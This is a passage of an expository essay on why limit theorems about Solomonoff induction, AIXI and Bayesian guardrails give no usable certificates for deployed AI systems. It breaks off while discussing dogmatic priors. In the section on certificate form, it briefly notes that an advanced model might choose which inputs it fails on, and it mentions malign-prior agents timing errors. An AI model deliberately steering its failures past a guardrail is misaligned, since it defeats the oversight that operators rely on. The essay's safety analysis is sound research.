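# Why asymptotic guarantees rarely certify deployed AI systems: lessons from Solomonoff induction and AIXI

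## What does a guarantee "in the limit" promise, and what must a certificate state?

An asymptotic guarantee is a theorem about what a system does as its data, running time or computing power grows without limit. The most familiar example is the law of large numbers, by which the share of heads in an endless series of coin tosses converges to the coin's probability of heads. Philosophers have relied on such results since the nineteenth century. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, traces the practice to Charles Sanders Peirce, who defended induction on the ground that it must eventually correct its own errors if people persist in it. AI safety researchers now use limit theorems too. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is looking for proofs that a training process will meet a specification given enough resources, such as training time, network capacity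 and good human data.

The people who run an AI system have fixed amounts of data and computing power, and they must decide today whether to let the system act. For that they need a non-asymptotic guarantee, which holds at a given time and involves only finite quantities. A certificate would be better still, because it is a non-asymptotic guarantee about their particular system, with numbers someone can compute and premises someone can check.

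### The vocabulary

Many of the theorems concern Bayesian learners. Such a learner starts from a set of theories, where a theory is any account of the world that assigns probabilities to observations. Take two theories about a coin: it is fair, or it lands heads 60% of the time. The prior is the weight of each theory before any data come in, say one half each. The posterior is its weight once Bayes' rule has taken the data D into account:

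P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) · P(D | τ′)

Here τ is one theory and the sum runs over all of them. Eight heads in ten tosses are 2.75 times as probable under the 60% theory as under the fair one, so the weight of the 60% theory rises from 50% to 73%. A Bayesian mixture predicts with the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. In the example, this gives a 57% chance of heads on the next toss.

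Two assumptions are very common. Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when every observation comes from the same source and none influences another, like tosses of a coin that never wears down. Realizability means that the true theory is among those under consideration and has positive prior weight. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, realizability fails for the learner above, which is called misspecification. As tosses accumulate, the learner puts more weight on the 60% theory, and its forecast never reaches 70%.

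The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine. A million zeros have a small K because a one-line program prints them, while a record of a million fair coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record. No program can compute K for every object, which matters because Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that mixes all computable theories, gives more weight to those with lower K.

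A guardrail is a component that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. A hospital's guardrail might refuse any dose whose estimated chance of poisoning the patient exceeds one in 10,000. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, which uses a trained approximation of a Bayesian posterior as the guardrail.

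### Three statements about one coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias n times and uses the share of heads to estimate the bias. A guarantee about this estimate can be a limit, a rate or a finite bound.

| Kind of statement | For the coin | Its use to someone with 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The estimate converges to the true bias | None |
| Rate | The typical error shrinks like 1/√n | Four times as many tosses would halve the error, whatever it is now |
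| Finite bound | An error of at least ε has probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²) | An error of 5 percentage points or more has probability at most 1.35% |

A rate of this kind bounds the typical error by C/√n for some constant C. For the coin, C is easy to find. The standard deviation of the estimate is at most 1/(2√n), so we can take C to be 1/2. The rate then gives a bound for any finite number of tosses, such as about 1.6 percentage points after 1,000. In harder problems, C often depends on what the learner is trying to find out.

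The finite bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For a fair coin, the real probability of an error of five percentage points after 1,000 tosses is under 0.2%, and the bound overstates it roughly eightfold. At 100 tosses the same formula gives 121%, which is vacuous because no probability can exceed 100%. Getting a useful bound requires more tosses or a sharper theorem.

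### An N that nobody can name

Convergence has an exact meaning. For every margin of error, however small, there exists a number N such that the error stays below the margin at every step from N onward. Now take any predictor that converges and replace its first trillion outputs with nonsense. The altered predictor converges as well: where the old proof used N, the new one uses N or a trillion, whichever is larger. Long-run averages offer no protection either, because a trillion errors divided by an ever-growing number of steps tends to zero. A guardrail that approves everything for its first trillion decisions and works flawlessly afterwards therefore has the same limit as one that works from the start. At a thousand decisions a second, the bad phase would last about 32 years. (The argument assumes that the early outputs do not change the later data. An agent that acts on the world can do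 damage that no later learning repairs.)

Statisticians know well that a guarantee in the limit does not constrain what happens at any particular sample size. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, describes an estimator that returns 42 for every sample smaller than ten billion and the standard estimate otherwise. It is asymptotically equivalent to the standard estimator. Geyer quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who wrote that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

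Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee of the same form for guardrails in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They consider a learner with i.i.d. data and a countable list of theories that includes the true one. At each time t, the learner picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. They prove that there exists an N such that, for all t beyond N, this cautious theory's estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. A guardrail that used the estimate after N would therefore err only on the side of caution. But the theorem gives no value for N, which can differ from one run of data to the next, and nothing observable happens when t passes it, so an operator at step 50,000 cannot tell whether the system has passed N.

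The strength of a guarantee in the limit depends on the order of "there exists" and "for every". Lin distinguishes uniform convergence, where the same number of observations N is enough in every possible world, from pointwise convergence, where each world can have its own N. Suppose we ask whether all ravens are black, and any counterexample will eventually be observed. Someone who answers yes until a non-black raven appears, and no afterwards, will converge to the truth in every world. But no single N is enough for all worlds, because the first non-black raven may appear after any number of black ones.

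N can vary greatly, even for coin tosses. Bengio and Cohen note that the logarithm of the posterior odds for the true theory over a rival rises on average by a fixed amount per observation, and that this amount measures how easily data distinguish the two. If the rival theory is that the coin is fair and the odds start even, they typically pass 100 to 1 after about 230 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, but only after about 23,000 tosses of one that lands heads 51% of the time. Someone who doesn't know the coin's bias therefore can't tell in advance how many tosses they will need.

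A learner can be guaranteed to converge even when no rate of convergence can be guaranteed in advance. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) shows this for learners that sort cases into two classes. Even with no restriction on the rule to be learned, some learners converge for every noise-free source of data. But for any such learner and any schedule for its error to fall to zero, however slow, there is a source for which the error is at or above the schedule infinitely often.

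### What limit results are good for

Limit theorems can rule out a method. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey by Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf, gives the example of the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. Suppose nine labels in ten are +1 everywhere and the rest are noise. The best possible rule always answers +1 and is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest neighbour's label is also noise one time in ten, so the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong about 18% of the time, however much data it gets. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that taking a vote among several neighbours removes this excess error in the limit for every source of data, provided the number of neighbours grows with the sample but more slowly than the sample does.

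However, the limit test doesn't show how well a method performs on finite data. A vote among a fixed 100 neighbours also fails the test, though its error in this example is very close to 10%. Geyer's estimator passes even while its estimate stays at 42 for ten billion observations.

Limit results can also rule out approaches to reward learning, an example closer to AI safety. Reward learning tries to infer from data a numerical function that captures what a person wants. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) points out that most data sources do not identify a unique function, even with infinite data. With those sources, collecting more of the same data will not remove the ambiguity.

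Philosophers have tried to derive short-run norms from long-run convergence. Rudolf Carnap objected in 1945 that norms for the long run place no constraint on the short run. Lin's reply adds a second requirement, stability, which says that a method must never abandon the truth once it has reached it. Suppose someone has seen only black ravens and concludes that not all ravens are black. To converge in the world where all ravens are black, this person must switch to "all black" at some point while still seeing only black ravens. But in a world where a white raven appears just after the switch, the original conclusion was true and the person abandoned it, which violates stability. Convergence and stability together therefore rule out the original inference now. They constrain which conclusion to draw, but they don't give the probability that it is wrong after fifty ravens.

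Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, offer another defence of convergence theorems. For Bayesians whose probabilities a computer can calculate, convergence is guaranteed on exactly the algorithmically random data streams, roughly those that no computable test can identify as untypical. This answers sceptics who ask on which data streams convergence happens, but when it happens is a separate question.

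In everyday statistics, limit theory mostly supplies approximations, which people then test. Geyer calls it a heuristic and recommends checking it by simulation. In one of Geyer's examples, on the heritability of a trait, the limiting formula needed a correction for bias with 500 related individuals but not with 2,000. Clifton (2019), in *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument*, likewise treats a limit theory as a model of finite samples, and sometimes a poor one. Some "superefficient" estimators look excellent in standard limit theory but do badly at finite sample sizes. This approach relies mostly on simulation, which needs a credible model of the data. A geneticist with a pedigree has such a model, but someone deploying an AI system among millions of users may not.

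UK AISI similarly sees its proofs as only one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The case would also include evaluations and evidence that training converges. The team says a safety case of this kind is still far off.

### What a certificate must state

Hoeffding's inequality with the numbers filled in has all the parts of a certificate. The event is an estimate that misses by five percentage points or more. The time is after 1,000 tosses. The number is an upper bound of 1.35% on the event's probability, which anyone can compute. The premises are that the tosses are independent and the bias is constant, and a skeptic can examine the coin and how someone tosses it.

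A certificate of the same form for a guardrail might state that, over the next million decisions, the probability that the guardrail lets through even one action causing a specified kind of harm is at most one in a thousand, given premises that an auditor has checked for this system. The claim "the system becomes safe as training continues" gives no number of decisions, no probability bound and no checked premises, though it perhaps describes an event vaguely.

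*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* divides the work among three components. A world model describes what an action would cause, a specification defines the unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier produces the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Methods that would cover every case if they ran forever are at levels 6 and 7. Level 8 requires a known figure for how much remains uncovered after a finite run, level 9 a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 a proof short enough for people to check. They write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The ranking is a better guide to whether a system should be switched on than their formal definition of a guaranteed safe system, which is laxer and accepts an asymptotic guarantee.

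In the simplest example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still pass this test 37% of the time, so with 95% confidence one can claim only a rate below three per million. This claim also assumes that road conditions stay as they were during the test. If human drivers learn to bully self-driving cars, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest they might, the test no longer supports that bound.

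Theorems in the literature fall short of this form for several reasons. Many bound average error, but the harms people fear are rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a guardrail that approves every action has an error rate of only one in 10,000, yet it stops none of the dangerous actions. UK AISI adds that learning theory assumes the remaining failures occur at random, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might choose which inputs it fails on.

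Waiting times can be unbounded, as with the ravens, and sometimes no program can calculate them. In *Functional interpretation and the finite convergence principle*, Gerhardy cites Specker sequences, which a computer can generate but which converge at no computable rate. One such sequence comes from running all programs in parallel and adding 2 to the power −i to a running total when program number i halts. The total rises toward a limit. Anyone who could calculate when it had come within 2 to the power −i of that limit could also tell whether program i would ever halt, and Turing proved that no general method can do that.

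Uncomputability also limits verification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every compliant behavior once the behaviors are complex enough. This rules out a universal certifier, but certificates for single systems are still possible because a machine can check a proof supplied for a particular case.

Even when the rate is excellent, the number of examples needed can depend heavily on an unknown constant. Bousquet and colleagues show that a learner choosing from a finite list of classifiers improves exponentially fast. The exponent depends on how often the most accurate wrong classifier errs. With 1,000 classifiers, about 110 examples suffice to rule out all the wrong ones with 99% confidence if each errs at least one time in ten. If one of them errs only once in a million cases, the same calculation gives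 11.5 million examples, and the learner does not know which case applies.

A certificate must also state the guarantee's premises. A discussion under the blog post *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's site, describes an imaginary clustering algorithm that always finishes within a set number of steps, with an objective value at most three times the lowest possible. That guarantee needs no assumption about where the data came from, but guarantees about predictive accuracy do. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues includes a second bound on harm that drops the i.i.d. assumption and holds with high probability at every time, without waiting for N. It requires a cautiousness setting to be below a threshold proportional to the prior weight of the true theory. If one of 1,024 equally weighted theories is certain to be true, that weight is 1/1,024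 and the condition is trivial to check. For a deployed system, nobody knows the true theory's weight, or whether the theory is on the list at all.

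## How strong are the guarantees of Solomonoff induction?

One way to include the true theory among a Bayesian learner's hypotheses is to consider an enormous number of them. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, considers every computable theory. Its total error has a finite bound for every computable source of data, whether or not the data are i.i.d. This guarantee is much stronger than convergence alone, but nobody can use it to certify any individual prediction.

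### Two definitions of the universal mixture

Suppose the data are a sequence of bits. Solomonoff's predictor, M, has two standard definitions. The first uses a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. This one reads its program bit by bit and cannot erase what it has written. If fair coin tosses supply the program, M(x) is the probability that the output starts with the string x. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

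M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over the programs p whose output starts with x, leaving out any that extend a shorter one already in the sum. After x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

The second definition is a Bayesian mixture:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

Here ν is a theory, ν(x) is the probability it gives to x, and K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity. A theory that takes 10 bits to write down has a prior weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor (Hutter, 2007, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*).

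Some programs stop writing after a while, so M's probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1. Leonid Levin deliberately allowed theories with this shortfall, because no program can list all and only the computable theories without it. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 corrects the predictions. M is still uncomputable, though programs can approximate M(x) from below.

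### From prior weight to total error

Let μ be the true theory, and assume that it is computable. M(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them belongs to μ, so M(x) cannot be smaller than that term:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

Hutter calls this property dominance. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln [μ(x) / M(x)] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the left-hand side is a total over all steps so far, with one term per step that compares μ's prediction with M's. Now average over the strings that μ might produce. The average of each term is a relative entropy, a measure of disagreement that is never negative and is zero only when the two predictions agree. If d_t is the relative entropy at step t and E stands for the average, then

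E[d_1] + E[d_2] + … + E[d_n] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound covers the whole future.

Solomonoff published a version of the bound for squared errors in 1978. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) states it for mixtures over any countable list of theories, replacing K(μ) ln 2 with ln(1/w), where w is the true theory's prior weight. For a list of 1,024 equally weighted theories, the total is at most ln 1,024, or about 6.9, however long the learner runs.

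The bound is easiest to understand when the data contain no randomness. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence. The bound then limits M's total log loss to 1,000 ln 2. Each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, it adds at least ln 2 to that total, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. The predictor that prints nonsense for its first trillion steps would violate this bound.

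The total error is also unlikely to be much larger than its average. Hutter cites a result for the Hellinger distance, another measure of disagreement between predictions: the probability that the total distance exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by 20 or more is at most about one in 22,000. Choosing different weights could not improve the guarantees much. Any other computable prior of reasonable complexity improves the bound by at most a constant, and for most theories a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable.

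Part of the guarantee holds even if the true source is not computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a bound on regret, the extra loss that a mixture suffers compared with one of its theories. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what happened. On every sequence, wherever the data come from, M's total loss exceeds that of any theory in the mixture by at most that theory's complexity in bits. However, low regret only means that M does nearly as well as the best theory in the mixture, so if all the theories predict badly, M may too.

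### Thirty-five million errors without dates

Turning the cumulative bound into a certificate requires a number for K(μ). K is uncomputable, but an upper limit would be enough, and the length of any program that implements μ provides one. But whoever has such a program already knows the true theory and doesn't need M. If an operator instead assumed a limit, say a million bits (125 kilobytes), an auditor could not check it, because data that fit a simple theory so far may come from a much more complex one.

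Suppose we grant the million bits anyway. By Pinsker's inequality, the relative entropy is at least 2ε² whenever two predictions of the next bit differ by ε or more. The expected number of steps with a deviation of at least ε is therefore at most

K(μ) ln 2 / (2ε²)

With a million bits and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 35 million steps. At one prediction a second, that is 401 days of predictions that are off by ten percentage points or more. They could all come at the start, or in one block after a thousand years of excellent forecasts. (The malign prior argument adds that simulated agents inside some of the theories might choose the moment deliberately.)

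M can make an enormous mistake very late even if its total error is small. Consider a source that produces ones for the first 10^100 steps and zeros afterwards. A short program can describe it, so M's total error is small. But by the time the first zero arrives, M assigns almost all its probability to another one. If specifying the time of the switch takes 100 bits, M assigns that zero a probability on the order of 2^(−100).

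The same arithmetic applies to the hospital guardrail with its limit of one in 10,000. Suppose M only observes the hospital and estimates the risk of poisoning before each dose. When the true risk is at least 1% and M estimates it at one in 10,000 or less, the relative entropy is at least 0.036. With a million-bit theory, the bound allows about 19 million such doses, which at a 1% risk would poison around 190,000 patients. M may do better than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

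The bound is more useful for judging average accuracy. Over a billion steps, the same million-bit limit implies a root-mean-square error of under two percentage points per step. But dangerous situations do not arrive at random steps. Hutter says that total bounds suit settings where prediction continues indefinitely, and that after a fixed number of observations they give no guarantee about the next prediction.

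### What holds at a single step

Hutter also looked for a bound on the error at one particular step and found essentially only a weak one. Up to constant factors, the probability that M gives to the wrong bit at step n lies between

2^(−K(n)) and 2^(2Km − K(n))

where Km is the length of the shortest program whose output starts with the sequence up to that step. K(n), the complexity of the step number itself, is never much larger than the logarithm of n. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the upper limit is therefore vacuous until n has roughly 600 digits.

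For a very simple sequence, the two limits nearly coincide. After n ones in a row, M's probability for a zero is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is at most of order 1/n, which is roughly the probability a forecaster should give to the sun not rising after n sunrises. But the probability is higher when n has a short description, so M considers the sun more likely to fail to rise on day 2^20 than on a typical day around that time. Hutter partly defends this behaviour, since some things do happen on special dates, and programmers did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000.

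As Jan Leike points out in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), these jumps make convergence slower than any computable rate. Suppose f(n) is a computable function that tends to zero. For every number k, a short program can search for a step beyond k at which f is below 2^(−k). The program needs to contain little more than k itself, so the step it finds has complexity at most about 2 log₂ k. M's error on the all-ones sequence at that step is therefore at least of order 1/k². For large k this is far more than 2^(−k), so the error exceeds f at infinitely many steps.

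In the result by Bousquet and colleagues, each schedule had its own slow source of data, but here a single sequence, about the simplest there is, rules out every computable schedule. M's total error on this sequence is still a modest constant, and the error is tiny on most steps. This would suit an operator who could tolerate isolated failures, but a guardrail may need to work at exactly the step where the failure comes.

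In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) attribute the lack of useful guarantees for single predictions to universality. With a simple class such as i.i.d. data, accuracy after n observations is typically of order 1/√n, as in the coin example. But the class of all computable processes also includes ones that change their behaviour at any time a program can specify, and no amount of past data can rule all of these out.

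Their own theorem bounds the errors still to come after the learner has seen some data x. Up to a constant, the expected future total is at most

[K(μ | x) + K(length of x)] · ln 2

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ when given x. This can be a huge improvement. Suppose the data are one photograph repeated forever, with 512 × 512 pixels and 24 bits of colour per pixel. If the photograph is as complex as it could be, the original bound allows for about 6.3 million bits of error. Once M has seen the photograph, x contains almost everything there is to know about μ, and the bound on future errors shrinks to a constant.

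Unfortunately, the new bound depends on facts about the source that can't yet be determined from the data. A second source might show the same photograph 10,000 times and then switch to a different one of equal complexity. After 10,000 pictures the two sources have produced identical data, but K(μ | x) is close to zero for the first and about 6.3 million bits for the second, so nobody could tell from the pictures which bound applies.

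### The choice of universal machine

All these numbers depend on the universal machine that defines K. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so by the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes K by at most the interpreter's length. An interpreter of a million bits can add a million bits to K(μ), which permits another 35 million bad steps at ε = 0.1. Hutter omits such constants if their size is reasonable, and suggests that 100 is reasonable and perhaps even 2^30. An extra 2^30 bits would permit another 37 billion bad steps at the same ε.

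Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows how the choice of universal machine affects a particular prediction. In an ordinary programming language, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On some universal machines, which Neth calls "gruesome", the second sequence has the shorter program. After ten zeros, a predictor based on such a machine may put most of its probability on a one. This predictor and one based on the ordinary language both satisfy the cumulative bound, each with K defined by its own machine or language.

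The reassurance that invariance offers again depends on the order of "there exists" and "for every". For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit of data tends to zero as the amount of data grows. But if the data are fixed first and the machines are chosen afterward, the difference can be what Sterkenburg calls "literally anything". Someone who must make a decision from 1,000 observations is in the second situation.

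Hutter accepts that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary and suggests giving M all of our scientific knowledge as earlier data. The sequence would then be much longer than the interpreter between any two reasonable machines, so the choice of machine would matter less. That seems right for everyday predictions, but it leaves open which machines count as reasonable. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter examined whether some machines are more natural than others but reached no firm answer.

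### Keeping only the best theory

Averaging over a vast number of theories takes a lot of computation. The usual shortcut is to predict with only the theory that has the highest posterior weight. Poland and Hutter study this shortcut as minimum description length (MDL), so called because the chosen theory gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. The predictions still converge to the truth if the true theory is among the candidates. However, the bound on the total squared error rises from ln(1/w) to a multiple of 1/w, where w is the true theory's prior weight. If that theory takes K bits to describe, w is about 2^-K, so the bound rises from order K to order 2^K.

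| Complexity of the true theory | Bound for the full mixture | Bound for the best single theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.9 | 21,504 |
| 20 bits | 13.9 | 22 million |
| 1,000,000 bits | 693,147 | A number with over 301,000 digits |

The last column uses Poland and Hutter's constant of 21. They also show with an example that the exponential growth can actually occur. Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted theories. Under the true theory, every bit is a 1. Under each of the 1,023 rivals, the 1s stop at a different step and only 0s follow. Each new 1 in the data refutes exactly one rival, and the surviving theories remain equally weighted.

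Suppose the learner breaks each tie in favour of the rival that predicts a zero next. It will then wrongly predict a zero with certainty 1,023 times in a row. The full mixture first gives a zero a probability of only one in 1,024, because only one of the 1,024 theories predicts it. This probability rises as rivals are ruled out but never exceeds one half, and over the whole run the mixture's probabilities for the wrong bit add up to about 6.5. The mixture does better because it still gives weight to the theories that disagree with the favourite.

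Other examples are less alarming. In an earlier paper, *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, Poland and Hutter found that the total error can be exponentially large even when all the theories are coins with different biases. But it builds up from small errors that shrink like 1/n over an extremely long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. They also cite results showing that for i.i.d. data the error falls quickly if the prior puts little enough weight on its long tail of theories. The cumulative bound therefore does not show whether the shortcut is harmless or terrible in a given case.

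This matters for AI because training usually produces one model. Poland and Hutter point out that training a neural network with a complexity penalty is, in the abstract, an approximate search for the MDL theory. If a guardrail's network represents a single best guess about the world, its developers cannot apply the mixture's bound, even if that guess has the highest posterior weight. They would have to show that the network approximates the average over theories, including the unlikely ones under which a proposed action is dangerous.

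### Can anyone use a universal predictor?

Philosophers disagree about whether M is even a useful ideal. The dispute starts from Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor considers at most 50% likely. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never does better than chance on it. A predictor that learns every computable pattern must therefore be uncomputable, as M is.

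Neth argues that two defences of Solomonoff induction do not work together. The first answers the objection that M depends on the choice of machine by pointing out that predictors based on different machines almost surely agree in the limit. The second answers the objection that M is uncomputable by saying that we can use computable approximations. But by Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. If two approximations exclude different sequences, a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that at least one of them gives positive probability to a future in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. We could require all approximations to exclude the same sequences, but that would rule out some computable patterns before we see any data, which Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid.

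An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that a person's real probabilities could be M's, with the approximations used only to calculate them. Neth answers that any physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what it would mean to have M's probabilities. This answer seems convincing for an AI system, because a developer can test and deploy only the approximation. A certificate therefore has to be about the approximation.

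Solomonoff defended M as a "gold standard" that practical methods can approach without reaching. Sterkenburg objects that this standard is too easy to meet, because for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and limits on computation so that the predictor counts as an approximation of M. He applies the point to a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, which found that randomly chosen neural networks favour functions that a standard algorithm can compress. This is an interesting finding about the networks' inductive bias, their built-in preference for some patterns over others. But calling that bias an approximation of M adds nothing to the finding and does not give the networks M's guarantees.

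Sterkenburg also doubts that M vindicates Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. M converges because it dominates every theory in the mixture, and any positive weights would achieve that. Simplicity does affect the size of the error bound, since the bound depends on the true theory's weight. But if the true theory is complex, a prior that favours simple theories makes the bound worse.

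Others are willing to give up universality. Huttegger and colleagues argue that computable probabilities are the right model for reasoners with limited computing power, and Neth notes that the dilemma doesn't threaten subjective Bayesians, who never expected a prior free of assumptions. The finite bound doesn't require universality. A computable mixture over 1,024 equally weighted theories has a total expected error of at most 6.9 if one of them is true, and two such mixtures that both include the true theory will come to agree with it. The developer then has to justify the choice of theories.

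## What is lost when the universal predictor must choose actions, as AIXI does?

Solomonoff's predictor does not influence the data it receives. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses the same kind of universal mixture to choose actions, and its actions affect what it observes next. The guarantee on total prediction error then covers only predictions about the results of the actions AIXI takes. It does not ensure that those actions are good, and in some computable environments AIXI acts badly forever.

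### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A theory of the world is now an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after every possible history. A policy is a rule that selects an action after every history.

The value of a policy is the reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards discounted. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before it, the value at step t is

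V = (1 − γ) · E[r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …]

The factor 1 − γ keeps V between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of one half at every step has a value of 0.5, and giving up one such reward now lowers the value by 0.05. Rewards 44 or more steps away together carry less than 1% of the weight. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining weight is negligible, such as below 1%.

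AIXI doesn't know the true environment, so it averages over all computable ones. If w(ν | h) is the posterior weight of environment ν after history h, the value of a policy π in the mixture ξ is

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν)

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI as a policy that maximizes expected discounted reward across possible environments ν, with prior weights of 2^(−K(ν)). AIXI has no separate mechanism for exploration. It tries an unfamiliar action when the expected discounted reward from the information gained exceeds the reward it gives up. AIXI is uncomputable, though programs such as AIXItl and MC-AIXI approximate it with limited resources.

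### What the agent never learns

Dominance also gives agents a convergence guarantee. If the true environment is in the mixture, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. This on-policy convergence holds for any policy the agent might follow. But as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* stresses, the agent doesn't learn the value of actions it doesn't take.

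Bayes' rule changes the relative weight of two theories only when they give different probabilities to what the agent observes. Suppose an agent in a hospital always prescribes drug A. Under two theories, A cures 60% of patients, but drug B cures 90% under one and only 10% under the other. Both theories give the same probability to every outcome the agent sees, so the ratio of their weights is the same after a million patients as at the start. By then the agent's forecasts for drug A are excellent, but its estimate of drug B's cure rate still comes entirely from the prior.

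A guardrail that learns only from the results of approved actions has a similar problem. If it misclassifies a safe action as dangerous, it blocks the action and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. It does get evidence when it approves a dangerous action, but only through the harm that results.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for an agent that starts without knowing its environment. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best achievable value to tend to zero in every environment of the class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the average gap over all steps so far. A weakly optimal agent may therefore make serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps they take up tends to zero.

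Both standards compare the agent with the best policy available from its current situation. If the agent has entered a trap where every action earns nothing, the best policy also earns nothing, so the agent counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter point out this problem themselves and consider it hard to avoid when some mistakes are irreversible.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments. Orseau (2010) refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* and extended the result to any fixed prior. The proof shows that AIXI stops exploring in a certain environment, then changes that environment after AIXI has stopped.

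In the original environment, a safe action gives a reward of one half every time. An exploratory action leads into a stretch without rewards before the agent can return to the start. These stretches grow longer, so exploring at step t has a value of at most 1/t. Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often. By on-policy convergence, its estimate of its own value would have to approach the truth, so it would sink towards zero at the steps where it explores. But the true environment has some prior weight w in AIXI's mixture, and because it is deterministic and predicts every observation correctly, its weight never falls below w. The safe action therefore always offers an estimated value of at least w/2. Since AIXI maximizes estimated value, it would not explore once the estimate for exploring fell below w/2, so it must eventually stop exploring for good.

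A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has seen the same history in both environments, so it keeps taking the safe action and receiving one half. This shortfall of one half never shrinks, so AIXI fails even the weak standard. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The proof doesn't establish how soon AIXI stops. If describing the environment takes 100 bits, w is about 2^(−100), and the contradiction arises only after 1/t falls below w/2, which takes more than 2^100 steps. But a Bayesian agent can also give up early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step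 never coming, 1/4 to its being the very first step, and less and less to later steps.

With γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action immediately raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the agent should explore at the beginning. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever pay is one in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the familiar action. Given its prior and discount factor, the agent rationally never tries again, so it will not find out if the uncertain action starts paying at step 1,000.

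### A prior that can justify almost any policy

How much AIXI explores depends on its prior, and Leike and Hutter show that a universal prior can suppress exploration almost completely. They start from any computable policy π, for instance "do nothing". They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to zero and stays there forever. Their new mixture is

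ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has positive weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is a universal mixture as well. (The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows.) Leike and Hutter call the corresponding prior "dogmatic".

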